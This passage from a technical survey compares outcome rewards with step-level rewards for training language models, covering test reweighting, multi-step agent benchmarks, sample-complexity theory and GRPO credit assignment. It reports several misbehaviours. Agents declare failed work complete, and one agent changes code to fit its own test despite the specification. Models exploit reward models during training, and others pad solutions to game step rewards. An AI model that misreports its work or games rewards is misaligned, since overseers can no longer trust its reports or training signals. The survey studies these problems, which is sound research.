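They trace this to the number of easy tests. Suppose a problem has 18 ordinary tests, each passed by 90% of attempts, and two difficult tests, each passed by 10%. The average attempt passes 82% of the tests. A program that passes all the ordinary tests and neither difficult one scores 90%, so training encourages it. A program that passes both difficult tests but fails four ordinary ones scores 80%, so training discourages it, even though it solved the part the model usually gets wrong.

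Their remedy gives test $j$ the weight

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the share of attempts that pass the test, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate, $\alpha$ gives extra weight to difficult tests, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Leaving aside the last two, the 18 ordinary tests in the example together count as much as the two difficult ones. The first program then scores 1, which is exactly the group's average, and the second scores 1.78.

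The table gives CodeElo results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that could attempt each problem up to four times, with test results after each attempt.

| Reward in training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All tests passed or not (GRPO) | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4% |
| Reweighted tests | 37.6% |
| All tests passed or not, in the new system | 34.7% |
| The same, plus share of tests passed | 35.8% |
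| The same, plus reweighted tests | 40.4% |

The new system also differs from the GRPO baseline in other ways, such as favoring solutions that take fewer attempts. The fairest measure of reweighted partial credit is therefore the increase from 34.7% to 40.4%, or nearly six points. Unweighted partial credit added only one point. Across six benchmarks, the full method beat GRPO by an average of 3.1 points when the model could make several attempts and 1.3 points when it could make one.

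The calculation added 0.1 seconds to each round of training, less than 0.02% of the total time. For comparison, Wang, Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the attempts. With one attempt per problem, this did 2.2 points worse than their method, and with several attempts, training became unstable and collapsed. They did not compare partial credit with a PRM that scores lines, so it is unclear whether locating errors would improve results further. Partial credit is, however, a stronger baseline for such a PRM than all-or-nothing rewards.

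### Errors that last and errors that feedback repairs

Contest programs are short, and a model can rewrite them from scratch. Agents often work for hours on files they have already changed, so an unnoticed mistake has more chances to cause harm.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on tasks of controlled, increasing length involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success declined slowly, then dropped sharply at a length that depended on the kind of task. The paper attributes the drop partly to errors that compound from step to step, but the success rates alone can't establish this, because some of the longer tasks were made by joining several independent ones. An agent that completes each of five unrelated tasks 80% of the time will complete all five only 33% of the time, even if errors in one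 task never affect another.

The failed attempts are more informative. In one, an agent built a database table but forgot to exclude deleted records. Nothing indicated the mistake, and every later analysis used that table and gave inflated results. In another, a command failed without an error message or any other sign of a problem, and the agent went on as though it had worked.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, measured persistence over much longer work. Each of their 69 software projects has 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a complete request, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of the programming language Lua to the next, and is allotted two to four hours. The agent starts each step from its own earlier code, and a separate verifier grades the result. Nine models attempted every project four times.

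The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of its attempts without failing a step. If the steps were independent, it would pass all eight only about 1% of the time ($0.568^8$), so successes and failures evidently cluster. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

Inherited errors can explain part of this gap. Most verifiers retest earlier features, so an unrepaired fault can cause one step after another to fail. But weak models and difficult projects also produce clusters of failures, even if no error carries over. Zeng and colleagues propose separating these causes by starting each step from a correct solution to the previous ones, but they have not yet run this experiment.

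Their analysis of the failures does show that many errors remained because the agent never detected them. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway. Lack of time was rarely the reason, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit.

Many of these agents had tested their work, but against their own understanding of the task. One agent's program for laying out web pages passed every public test, even though the agent had implemented a feature called floats wrongly. Only two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests. Another agent reversed the order of two arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the correct specification was in its workspace.

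On the same steps, agents mostly differed in what they checked their work against. One found and installed an independent test suite for its encryption software, then fixed the bugs it exposed. In a migration project, two agents made the same unnecessary library upgrade, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One compared the new version with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. The other did not make this comparison and failed the step.

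Feedback helps more with some kinds of error than with others. *Beyond Binary* reports how its 8-billion-parameter model performs before further training, first with one attempt and then with up to four, where the model receives the results of each attempt before making the next.

| Task set | One attempt | Up to four attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 95.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 35.9% | 58.3% |
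| BigCodeBench, difficult subset | 16.4% | 41.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.1% | 28.1% |
| CodeElo | 20.8% | 22.7% |

With feedback, the model fixed a large share of its errors on BigCodeBench, where programs have to call many different library functions. A message about a missing argument or an unexpected data type often points to the fix. On the contest problems, a failed test usually means that the method is wrong or too slow, and the message does not suggest a better one. Extra attempts alone probably do not explain the gains, since the model had just as many attempts on the contest problems.

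These results suggest that a learned check on each line adds little when running the program already exposes an error and the model can fix it. They also suggest that step checks are more useful for faults that execution does not reveal, such as a missing filter or a misread specification, provided the checker has information the agent has not used. *Multi-step SWE* uses its step verifiers for grading rather than as feedback, so it does not measure how much agents would gain from seeing the verdicts.

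### What counts as a correct step for an agent

Judging an agent's individual steps requires labels that are harder to define than labels for lines of algebra. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts by five models at tasks from four existing benchmarks. The table shows how often the quality of a step did not match the outcome of the attempt.

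| Tasks | Incorrect steps in successful attempts | Correct steps in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several lookups | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA: research with web tools | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL: calls to software tools | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench: customer service | 8.0% | 47.3% |

An outcome check would mislabel every correct step in the failed attempts. That is a strong reason to look for finer feedback, especially on the tool tasks, where nearly two thirds of the steps in those attempts were correct.

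However, some failures are omissions. Fan, Ye and colleagues give an example in which an agent accepts a user's claim without using a tool to verify it. For instance, a customer might claim to hold a refundable ticket, and the agent might greet the customer, ask which card to use and pay the refund without looking up the booking. The first two messages contain no error, because the agent could still have looked up the booking after either of them. The omission becomes a mistake only when the agent pays. A labeller can mark the payment as incorrect but can't label the missing lookup, because there is no message for it.

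An outcome check can also miss the skipped lookup, because if the customer was telling the truth, the refund was right even though the agent broke the rules. A label based on rollouts would give the early messages full credit as long as the agent usually performs the lookup later, which is reasonable because the agent can still do it. To catch the omission in time, a checker must test for the required lookup just before the payment. *AgentProcessBench* does not count how many failures involve omissions, but the agents in *Multi-step SWE* that stopped without an independent check suggest that omissions matter in long coding work too.

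Counting correct steps can also reward an agent for doing little. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had fewer chances to go wrong. An agent that persists after a mistake can receive many negative labels in a row.

Language models do not yet apply these labels reliably. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking switched on was the best of the 20 models that Fan, Ye and colleagues tested as judges. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, but it found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of attempts. On the longest quarter of the attempts, the judges' accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points. The judges whose errors the researchers examined labelled too many steps as correct and had the most trouble with exploratory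 steps, whose usefulness often becomes clear only later.

Even so, imperfect step labels helped select finished attempts. On GAIA, each judge chose among eight attempts per question. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose a correct attempt for 56.6% of questions when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and for 54.7% when it chose by the proportion of correct steps. Accuracy rose to 64.2% when it first kept the attempts it judged successful and then ranked them by their steps. A majority vote was right for 49.1% of questions, and 77.4% had at least one correct attempt. All five judges did better with the combined method than with the outcome verdict alone, but the test had only 53 questions, and two of the judges improved by just one question.

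The definition of an incorrect step affected these results as much as the choice of method. When the judges labelled each step independently, without carrying an error forward to the steps that relied on it, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Carrying errors forward seems to help only if the judge can tell which later steps depend on the mistake.

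## Whether learning from outcomes alone needs more data: the theory

When a model or verifier learns less from outcome labels than from step labels, the outcome labels may contain too little information, or the training method may fail to use the information they contain. To separate these explanations, theorists ask how many labelled attempts even the best possible method would need.

Judging by the number of labels, outcomes should be much harder to learn from than steps. A solution with $H$ steps can have $H$ step labels but only one outcome label. If every label is yes or no, the outcome label provides at most one bit and the step labels provide up to $H$ bits. Credit assignment should therefore get harder as solutions get longer.

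However, this count treats each attempt separately, and a learner can compare attempts that share steps. Suppose a task has two steps, the first done by method A or B and the second by method C or D, and each attempt gets a total score. If A followed by C scores 5, B followed by C scores 3, and A followed by D scores 4, the learner can infer that A is worth 2 more than B and C is worth 1 more than D, even though no individual step was scored. The theoretical results mostly concern when such comparisons are possible and how many a learner needs.

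### What the data have to cover

Suppose a learner has a fixed collection of attempts by one model and wants to find a better policy, meaning a way of choosing steps. The collection helps only if it includes the steps that a good policy would choose. Coverage measures how well the collection includes those steps.

For example, a path might have 20 junctions, and at each one it splits into two branches that rejoin before the next. The best policy is to go left every time, but the data come from walkers who flip a coin at each junction. About half of them go left at any given junction, so the data include plenty of examples of each good choice. However, only about one walker in a million goes left all 20 times.

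Theorists express this difference with two ratios. Let $\pi$ be the policy of interest and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ the one that produced the data, and let $d(\cdot)$ be the probability that a policy visits a situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there, or that it produces a whole attempt $\tau$:

$$C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}.$$

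In the walk, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Similar ratios determined how much work sampling with a verifier takes, but here they determine how much data a learner needs. With a reward for every step, data requirements usually grow with $C_{\text{sa}}$. The usual analysis of outcome labels used $C_{\text{traj}}$ instead, because each label belongs to a whole attempt. If data requirements had to grow with $C_{\text{traj}}$, outcome supervision would need exponentially more data on long tasks.

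### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that the small ratio is enough for outcome labels too. They assume that each step has a true reward, that the outcome label is the sum of those rewards, and that the learner has a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Their method has three steps:

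1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, by least squares.
3. Use that candidate to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and run any learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total for policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the expected total under the fitted rewards. With $n$ attempts and probability at least $1-\delta$,

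$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant.

It is surprising that this works, because the fitted rewards can match the totals well and still be wrong for individual steps. For example, the reward for one step may be 0.3 too high and the reward for a later step 0.3 too low. A new policy that takes the first step without the second would then get a score that is too high.

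The walk shows why the data limit such errors. Suppose branches A and B rejoin at a junction that splits into C and D, and the fitted reward is 0.3 too high on A and 0.3 too low on C. The total for A–C is right, but other walkers took A–D, whose total is now 0.3 too high, and B–C, whose total is 0.3 too low, so the fit would not match their walks. Errors can go unnoticed only if A and B share the same error and C and D share the opposite one, because then every route's total is still right.

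The change-of-measure lemma of Jia and colleagues generalizes this. If the totals are accurate under the old policy, then at any commonly visited junction the error accumulated so far must be nearly the same for every route in, and the remaining error nearly the same for every route out. A new policy can therefore combine these routes differently without producing a large error. It may also visit junctions that were rare in the data, where the fit could be poor, but at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old policy did. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how unfamiliar the individual junctions are, rather than on how unfamiliar the whole routes are.

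Jia and colleagues conclude that any observed gap between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information. Their result holds "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The abstract of their 2025 machine-learning conference version omits this qualification, but it matters in practice because the number of attempts in the bound above grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps and a million for 100.

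Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much data learning from outcomes alone needs. In their setup, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so totals range from 0 to $H$, and the goal is a policy whose expected total is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Their algorithm needs on the order of $H^4 C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that on some problems every algorithm needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, even when the data cover the best policy well and each action has a predictable effect. With step rewards, the known lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

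Learning from outcome labels therefore takes $H$ times as many attempts to reach the same error, or gives $\sqrt{H}$ times the error for the same number of attempts. For 100 steps, that means 100 times as many attempts or 10 times the error. But each attempt with step rewards has 100 labels instead of one, so if a method reaches the lower bound for step rewards, the two kinds of supervision use about the same number of labels. Outcome supervision then makes sense if labelling costs much more than generating attempts. The rate is much the same when the data contain only people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

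### Progress as a step reward

Jia and colleagues also asked which step rewards a developer can safely derive from outcomes by running rollouts. They proved that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, which is what progress under a prover measures, leads to the same best policy as the original outcome reward. The reason is that progress adds up. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \Delta_t^{\mu}\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

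and since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, whatever maximises total progress also maximises success.

Rewarding the value of each prefix has no such guarantee. In an invented two-step task, the prover chooses equally often between two approaches. The safe approach succeeds 60% of the time, whatever the second step is. The other always succeeds if the prover does an exact calculation correctly and fails otherwise, but the prover does it correctly only 10% of the time. Overall, the prover succeeds 35% of the time.

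| Approach | Value after step 1 | Value after the best step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe approach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Exact calculation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.65 |

A model trained to maximise the sum of values would learn the safe approach, because the sum counts that approach's good prospects twice. It would succeed 60% of the time, although it could have learned to succeed every time. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the policy trained on values falls at least one third short of the best possible reward.

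This is a reason not to use value scores, such as *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, directly as rewards that training adds up. The objection doesn't apply to ranking finished solutions, because ranking doesn't add up the scores. The guarantee for progress covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. Inaccurate progress estimates weaken the guarantee, especially on long tasks and when coverage is poor.

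### When every step has to be right

So far, the outcome has been a sum of step results. In a mathematical proof, one invalid step can make the whole attempt fail, so the outcome behaves more like a product of yes-or-no step results. Ren and Xie prove that this product structure can make outcome labels exponentially worse.

Suppose the walk ends at a gate that opens only for a walker who took the right branch at all 20 junctions. The right branch may be left at one junction and right at another, and the learner doesn't know which. The walkers still flip coins, so half of them make the right choice at any given junction and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 2. How much data the learner needs now depends almost entirely on the labels:

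- With a label for every junction, one walk is enough. Wherever the walker was wrong, the other branch is right.
- With the number of right choices as a total, a little over 20 random walks are usually enough, because each one gives an equation and there are 20 unknowns.
- With only the gate's result, the learner needs about a million walks on average before the first success. A failure rules out only one of the 1,048,576 routes.

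After 10,000 failed walks, the learner has still learned almost nothing. Ren and Xie's lower bound on the worst-case expected loss is $\tfrac14(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H})$, which is about 0.245 for $n = 10{,}000$ and $H = 20$. Any method that learns from outcomes alone needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts to get the loss below 1/8. Process supervision therefore has an exponential advantage in this setting, even though the data cover every individual choice.

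They measure how much an outcome conceals by comparing two possible sets of step rewards, $r$ and $r'$, over the attempts in the data:

$$\kappa = \max_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R')^2\big]},$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the outcomes that the two sets would produce. Take two versions of the walk that differ only in which branch is right at junction 7. Their step rewards differ on every walk, so the top of the fraction is 1. If the outcome is the number of right choices, it also differs by 1 on every walk, and the ratio is 1. If the outcome is the gate's result, it differs on only two of the 1,048,576 routes, and the ratio is 524,288. Ren and Xie prove that outcome supervision needs only a polynomial amount of data for a class of problems where $\kappa$ and a related coefficient for planning stay small.

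### When the learner collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, the model usually generates new attempts as it learns, so it can seek out data it lacks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They measure difficulty by coverability, the coverage that the best possible data set would provide. When coverability is small and total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the number of attempts their algorithm needs to learn from outcomes grows as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. This is within about a factor of $H$ of the number needed by a comparable algorithm that uses step rewards.

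The algorithm has to estimate the step rewards and the values of situations together. If it fits the rewards first and then explores with them, it can fail completely, because a wrong reward estimate may keep it from reaching the situations where it would collect the data to correct that estimate.

Chen and colleagues also found a case in which step rewards greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs, even though the task has only two steps. The reward functions depend on $d$ unknown numbers. With step rewards, the learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, but with outcomes alone the number grows exponentially with $d$.

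A simple identity shows how adding two rewards can hide a signal:

$$x + \max(0, -x) = \max(0, x).$$

Suppose the learner must guess a hidden direction in a high-dimensional space, and $x$ measures how far the guess's match with that direction exceeds a threshold. The first step's reward is $x$ and the second's is $\max(0, -x)$. Nearly every guess falls short of the threshold, so the two rewards sum to exactly zero, and a learner who sees only the total can't tell a poor guess from a slightly better one. A learner who also sees the first step's reward gets a different number for each guess and can soon calculate the direction. Chen and colleagues prove their result by relating the outcome-only task to a known hard problem of this kind.

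The example doesn't contradict their positive result, because no manageable data set can cover so many possible directions. Step rewards make up for poor coverage here because they have a simple structure, lost in the outcome, that lets a learner generalise from guesses it has tried to guesses it hasn't.

### How quickly the signal from an early step fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks more narrowly whether outcomes can reveal if a particular step was sound. Emadi defines the state of a partial solution by its content rather than its exact words, so "that makes 90 rolls" and "there are 90 rolls in all" count as the same state. When different earlier states lead to the same later state, some information about the earlier step is lost.

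Two quantities determine how much remains. $\Delta^2$ measures how different the states are immediately after a sound step and a faulty one. The contraction rate $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that difference that can survive one further step. If step $t$ is followed by $H - t$ more steps, the difference in the outcomes is at most

$$\eta^{H-t} \Delta^2,$$

and the number of outcomes needed to detect it is at least about one divided by this quantity. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon,

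$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With $n$ outcomes, a learner can't reliably judge a step that lies further than this from the end.

If a solution is always on either the right track or the wrong one, and has a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step, then $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2 = 0.81$. With 10 steps to go, a solution on the right track ends up right 67% of the time, and one on the wrong track 33% of the time. With 50 steps to go, the figures are 50.3% and 49.7%, and thousands of outcomes would not reliably tell the two starting points apart.

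Emadi gives the example of a semiconductor process with 50 stages, a final test on 10,000 wafers and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. With $\eta = 0.85$, the critical horizon is $\ln(2000)/\ln(1/0.85) \approx 47$ stages, so the final test can't show whether the earliest stages worked properly. With $\eta = 0.90$, the horizon is 72 stages, and the final test may be enough. A small change in $\eta$ affects the horizon more than a large change in the amount of data. Doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages at $\eta = 0.85$ and between six and seven at $\eta = 0.90$.

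The formula gives only a necessary condition, so steps within the horizon can still be hard to judge. However, Emadi constructs examples in which the limit is achievable up to a constant.

If models never repair their errors and one wrong step ruins the solution, the rate $\eta$ is the probability $p$ that each step is right. At $p = 0.85$, a solution with no errors so far and 47 steps left succeeds only about once in 2,000 attempts, so its failure is weak evidence about the early steps. At $p = 0.99$, with the same $\Delta^2$ and $n$, the critical horizon is about 756 steps. The walk to the gate is the extreme case, with $p = 0.5$.

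An early step's effect on the outcome can therefore be too small to detect for two reasons. In the example with switching tracks, the model repairs its errors so often that the early step hardly affects the result. A developer who wants only right answers loses little by not learning about it. If errors are permanent and later steps usually fail, the early step has little effect on the current success rate but will matter greatly once the model gets better at the later steps. Step labels are much more valuable in this second case.

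### More rollouts or more checkpoints

One response to a weak signal is to run several rollouts from the same prefix and average the results. Emadi argues that this gives limited relief because the rollouts tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of results has correlation $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten rollouts are worth 3.6 and 500 are worth 5. In the case with $\eta = 0.85$, even unlimited rollouts would extend the critical horizon by only about ten steps, from 47 to 57. For a language model on GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, which limits the effective number to about two.

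This limit matters less for rollout labels. If a program samples rollouts from one prefix with independent randomness, their results are independent given that prefix, so eight rollouts provide eight independent samples for estimating its value. Results can still look correlated across a whole benchmark only because some questions are easier than others. The limit does apply to estimating whether a kind of step helps in general, because more rollouts from the same few questions can't replace new questions.

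A more basic obstacle is that the effect is small. In the example with switching tracks and 50 steps to go, the two success rates differ by about half a percentage point. Even reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to the size of the difference itself would take about 19,000 independent rollouts from each prefix.

Checkpoints help much more because they leave fewer steps between an action and the result used to judge it. If someone checks the state partway through, a learner can judge earlier steps by that result instead of the final outcome. The table applies Emadi's formula to an invented 100-step task with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, leaving out a constant that depends on the acceptable error rate.

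| Evenly spaced checkpoints | Longest distance to a check | Minimum attempts needed to judge the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 steps | 57 million |
| 1 | 50 steps | 17,000 |
| 3 | 25 steps | 290 |
| 9 | 10 steps | 25 |

Adding the first few checkpoints brings most of the benefit, so labelling every step would be wasteful here. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, even spacing is best, because the step furthest from its next check determines how much data the learner needs. The minimum number of checkpoints is $H/H_{\text{crit}}$, rounded up, minus one. In a simulated 20-step process with three checkpoints, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40% to 47% compared with placing them early, late or at random.

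If the rate varies, Emadi's rule places each checkpoint as far along as the data allow. Each step uses up $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ of a budget of about $\ln(n\Delta^2)$, and the next checkpoint goes just before the budget runs out. In an example with 50 customer contacts, the signal fades quickly over the first ten or so and slowly afterwards. The rule places a single checkpoint at contact 16. A checkpoint at the midpoint would be too late to judge the first contact.

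This rule assumes that the purpose of checking is to learn which steps were sound. If the purpose is to catch errors during generation, checks belong where the model makes the most errors, which may be different places. For example, a model might make most of its mistakes in one calculation whose result appears unchanged in the final answer. The outcome would clearly reveal such a mistake, so a checkpoint there would add little to learning, but it would still avoid generating further steps from a wrong result.

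### Which assumptions hold for language models

The equivalence between outcome and process supervision depends on different routes passing through the same states, which almost never happens in text. The state is the whole prefix, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a state again. Each state near the end then has only one route leading to it, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ becomes nearly as large as $C_{\text{traj}}$, which is about a million for the coin-flipping walkers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that work token by token. Their theorem still holds, but its guarantee can become too weak to be useful.

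A learner can restore some of the missing overlap by treating prefixes with the same meaning alike. If a reward model gives the same score to every prefix that has correctly established 90 rolls, evidence from one solution applies to the others. How well this works depends on which prefixes the reward model has learned to treat alike, which none of these theorems can guarantee. Emadi argues that the equivalence fails for long reasoning in any case, because coverage gets exponentially worse with length when every step might fail.

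Jia and colleagues define process supervision as seeing the true reward of each step, with rewards that add up to the outcome. In RLVR on mathematics, the only true reward is usually 1 for a right final answer. Under this definition, every step before the last would then have a reward of zero, so process and outcome supervision would provide identical data. The extra factor of $H$ that Ren and Xie found for hidden step rewards therefore does not arise in this case.

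The labels in PRM800K mark whether each line is valid and useful. The final-answer reward does not contain this information, so the equivalence theorem doesn't show that the labels are redundant. They can act as hints about how to earn the reward, as the junction labels did on the walk to the gate.

The value of the hints depends on how often the model already succeeds. The $2^H$ result assumes attempts that are no better than coin flips, but a pretrained model may get most steps right. With 20 steps and 95% accuracy per step, 36% of attempts succeed even if the model never repairs an error, so a group of 16 attempts will almost always contain a success to learn from, whereas at 50% accuracy it almost never will. The exponential advantage of step labels therefore matters most for problems that the model nearly always fails, and it shrinks as the model improves.

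When a language model adds a token to a text, the effect is completely predictable. For tasks with this property, Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm that learns from outcomes without a separate reward model. It fits a value function so that the rewards implied by the function's step-to-step changes add up to the outcome. But the amount of data it needs still grows with coverability, which can be exponential when every prefix is a separate situation.

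The comparison also changes if the training data contain correct outputs, so that the learner doesn't have to find them by trial and error. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares learning from complete chains of reasoning with learning from final outputs alone. With complete chains, the number of examples needed does not depend on the chain's length. With final outputs alone, it grows at most linearly with the length, though it can grow at almost any slower rate or not at all. Learning from outcomes therefore never requires exponentially more examples in this setting.

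Finding a rule that fits those examples is a separate problem. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) studies a simple text generator whose next-token probabilities depend on a fixed number of recent tokens. Complete chains make it possible to learn this generator in polynomial time. The paper also finds that the two forms of supervision differ substantially in how much computation they need, as well as how much data. Outcomes can therefore contain enough information to learn from and still be hard for a practical algorithm to use.

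Finally, a model can learn about steps from outcomes only if the steps largely determine the outcome. Fan, Cong and colleagues make this a condition of their argument that a judge rewarded only for verdicts will learn to check steps. If attempts often succeed despite bad steps or fail despite good ones, a judge can get better at predicting outcomes without getting better at checking steps. It can also avoid checking them if superficial features of a solution reveal the outcome. Proofs meet the condition well, since a proof is valid only if its steps are, but agent tasks often don't. In *AgentProcessBench*, for example, failed attempts contain many correct steps.

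## What happened when step rewards were used in training

The theorems about learning from outcomes concern the best possible method, but developers often use GRPO, which doesn't identify which steps led to the result.

### How GRPO spreads one reward over a whole attempt

Suppose a model attempts the bakery problem four times. Two attempts reach $23 and two do not, so the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5.

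| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: six sound lines | $23 | 1 | +1 |
| B: two errors that cancel | $23 | 1 | +1 |
| C: wrong product in line 2 | $19 | 0 | −1 |
| D: five sound lines, then a slip in the last subtraction | $18 | 0 | −1 |

The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers each token's probability. Here training reinforces B's two errors as much as A's sound lines, and it discourages D's first five lines as much as the error at the end. Over many groups, these training mistakes partly cancel out because sound lines appear more often in successful attempts.

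Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how common such misplaced credit is. They sampled 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and had every step judged separately. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct. The judge probably missed some errors, since 18 solutions had a wrong answer but no step marked as wrong.

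GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $G$ is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, four independent attempts will all succeed or all fail 12.5% of the time at $p = 0.5$ and 81% of the time at $p = 0.05$. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 41.7% of MATH problems and on 79.2% of a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.3% and 77.5%.

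A developer can add step rewards to an attempt's total before GRPO compares it with the rest of the group. This separates better failures from worse ones, but every token of an attempt still gets the same number. To treat steps differently, the developer has to add the step reward to the advantage itself:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i + w\, c_{i,k},$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $c_{i,k}$ is the credit for its step $k$, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose $w = 1$, a sound line gets a credit of +0.5 and a faulty one gets −1. The first five lines of attempt D then move from −1 to −0.5, and the last line moves to −2. The credit can be the step's own score or the sum of all scores from that step onwards, which also rewards a step for what it makes possible.

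### DeepSeek's case against trained reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* rejected trained reward models for reasoning tasks because the models being trained had exploited them during long reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to fix each weakness takes a lot of computation and complicates training. The paper also gives two reasons specific to PRMs. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale.

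DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, used rewards from fixed rules and went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. This shows that a large model can learn well without step rewards when problems have answer keys, but not how much high-quality step rewards would have added.

The developers did use reward models for helpfulness and safety, which no simple rule can check. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. Their main objection therefore applies to any trained judge, but less strongly to checks of reasoning steps that a program can do exactly.

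DeepSeek's later work on proofs, by Shao and colleagues, does train the model on scores from a learned verifier. In 2026, researchers at Alibaba and Microsoft worked on assigning credit to agents' individual steps, but they experimented with small open models, so their results don't show how either company trains its main products.

### How models game step rewards

Adding up step scores rewards longer solutions. If a PRM gives every sound line 0.9, the six-line bakery solution scores 5.4. A solution padded to 20 lines by restating the question and repeating the subtraction scores 18 for the same answer.

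Averaging the step rewards stops a solution from scoring higher just for being longer, but it lets harmless lines reduce the effect of an error on the score. If one line out of six is wrong, 83% of the steps are correct. Adding 14 restatements raises that share to 95%.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this kind of average to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. A program compared each of the model's steps with the calculations in a reference solution and rewarded the share that matched. It also penalised chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers then mixed this reward with the usual one for the final answer.

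| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – |

Measured validity was lower with step rewards than with outcome rewards, although the abstract says step rewards made reasoning more valid. The model trained only on step rewards wrote long chains of reasoning that contradicted themselves, yet it reached more correct answers. Adding a small outcome reward cut the average deviation from the reference length by almost half and lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy was measured on 1,319 test questions, but the other two measures were based on only 45.

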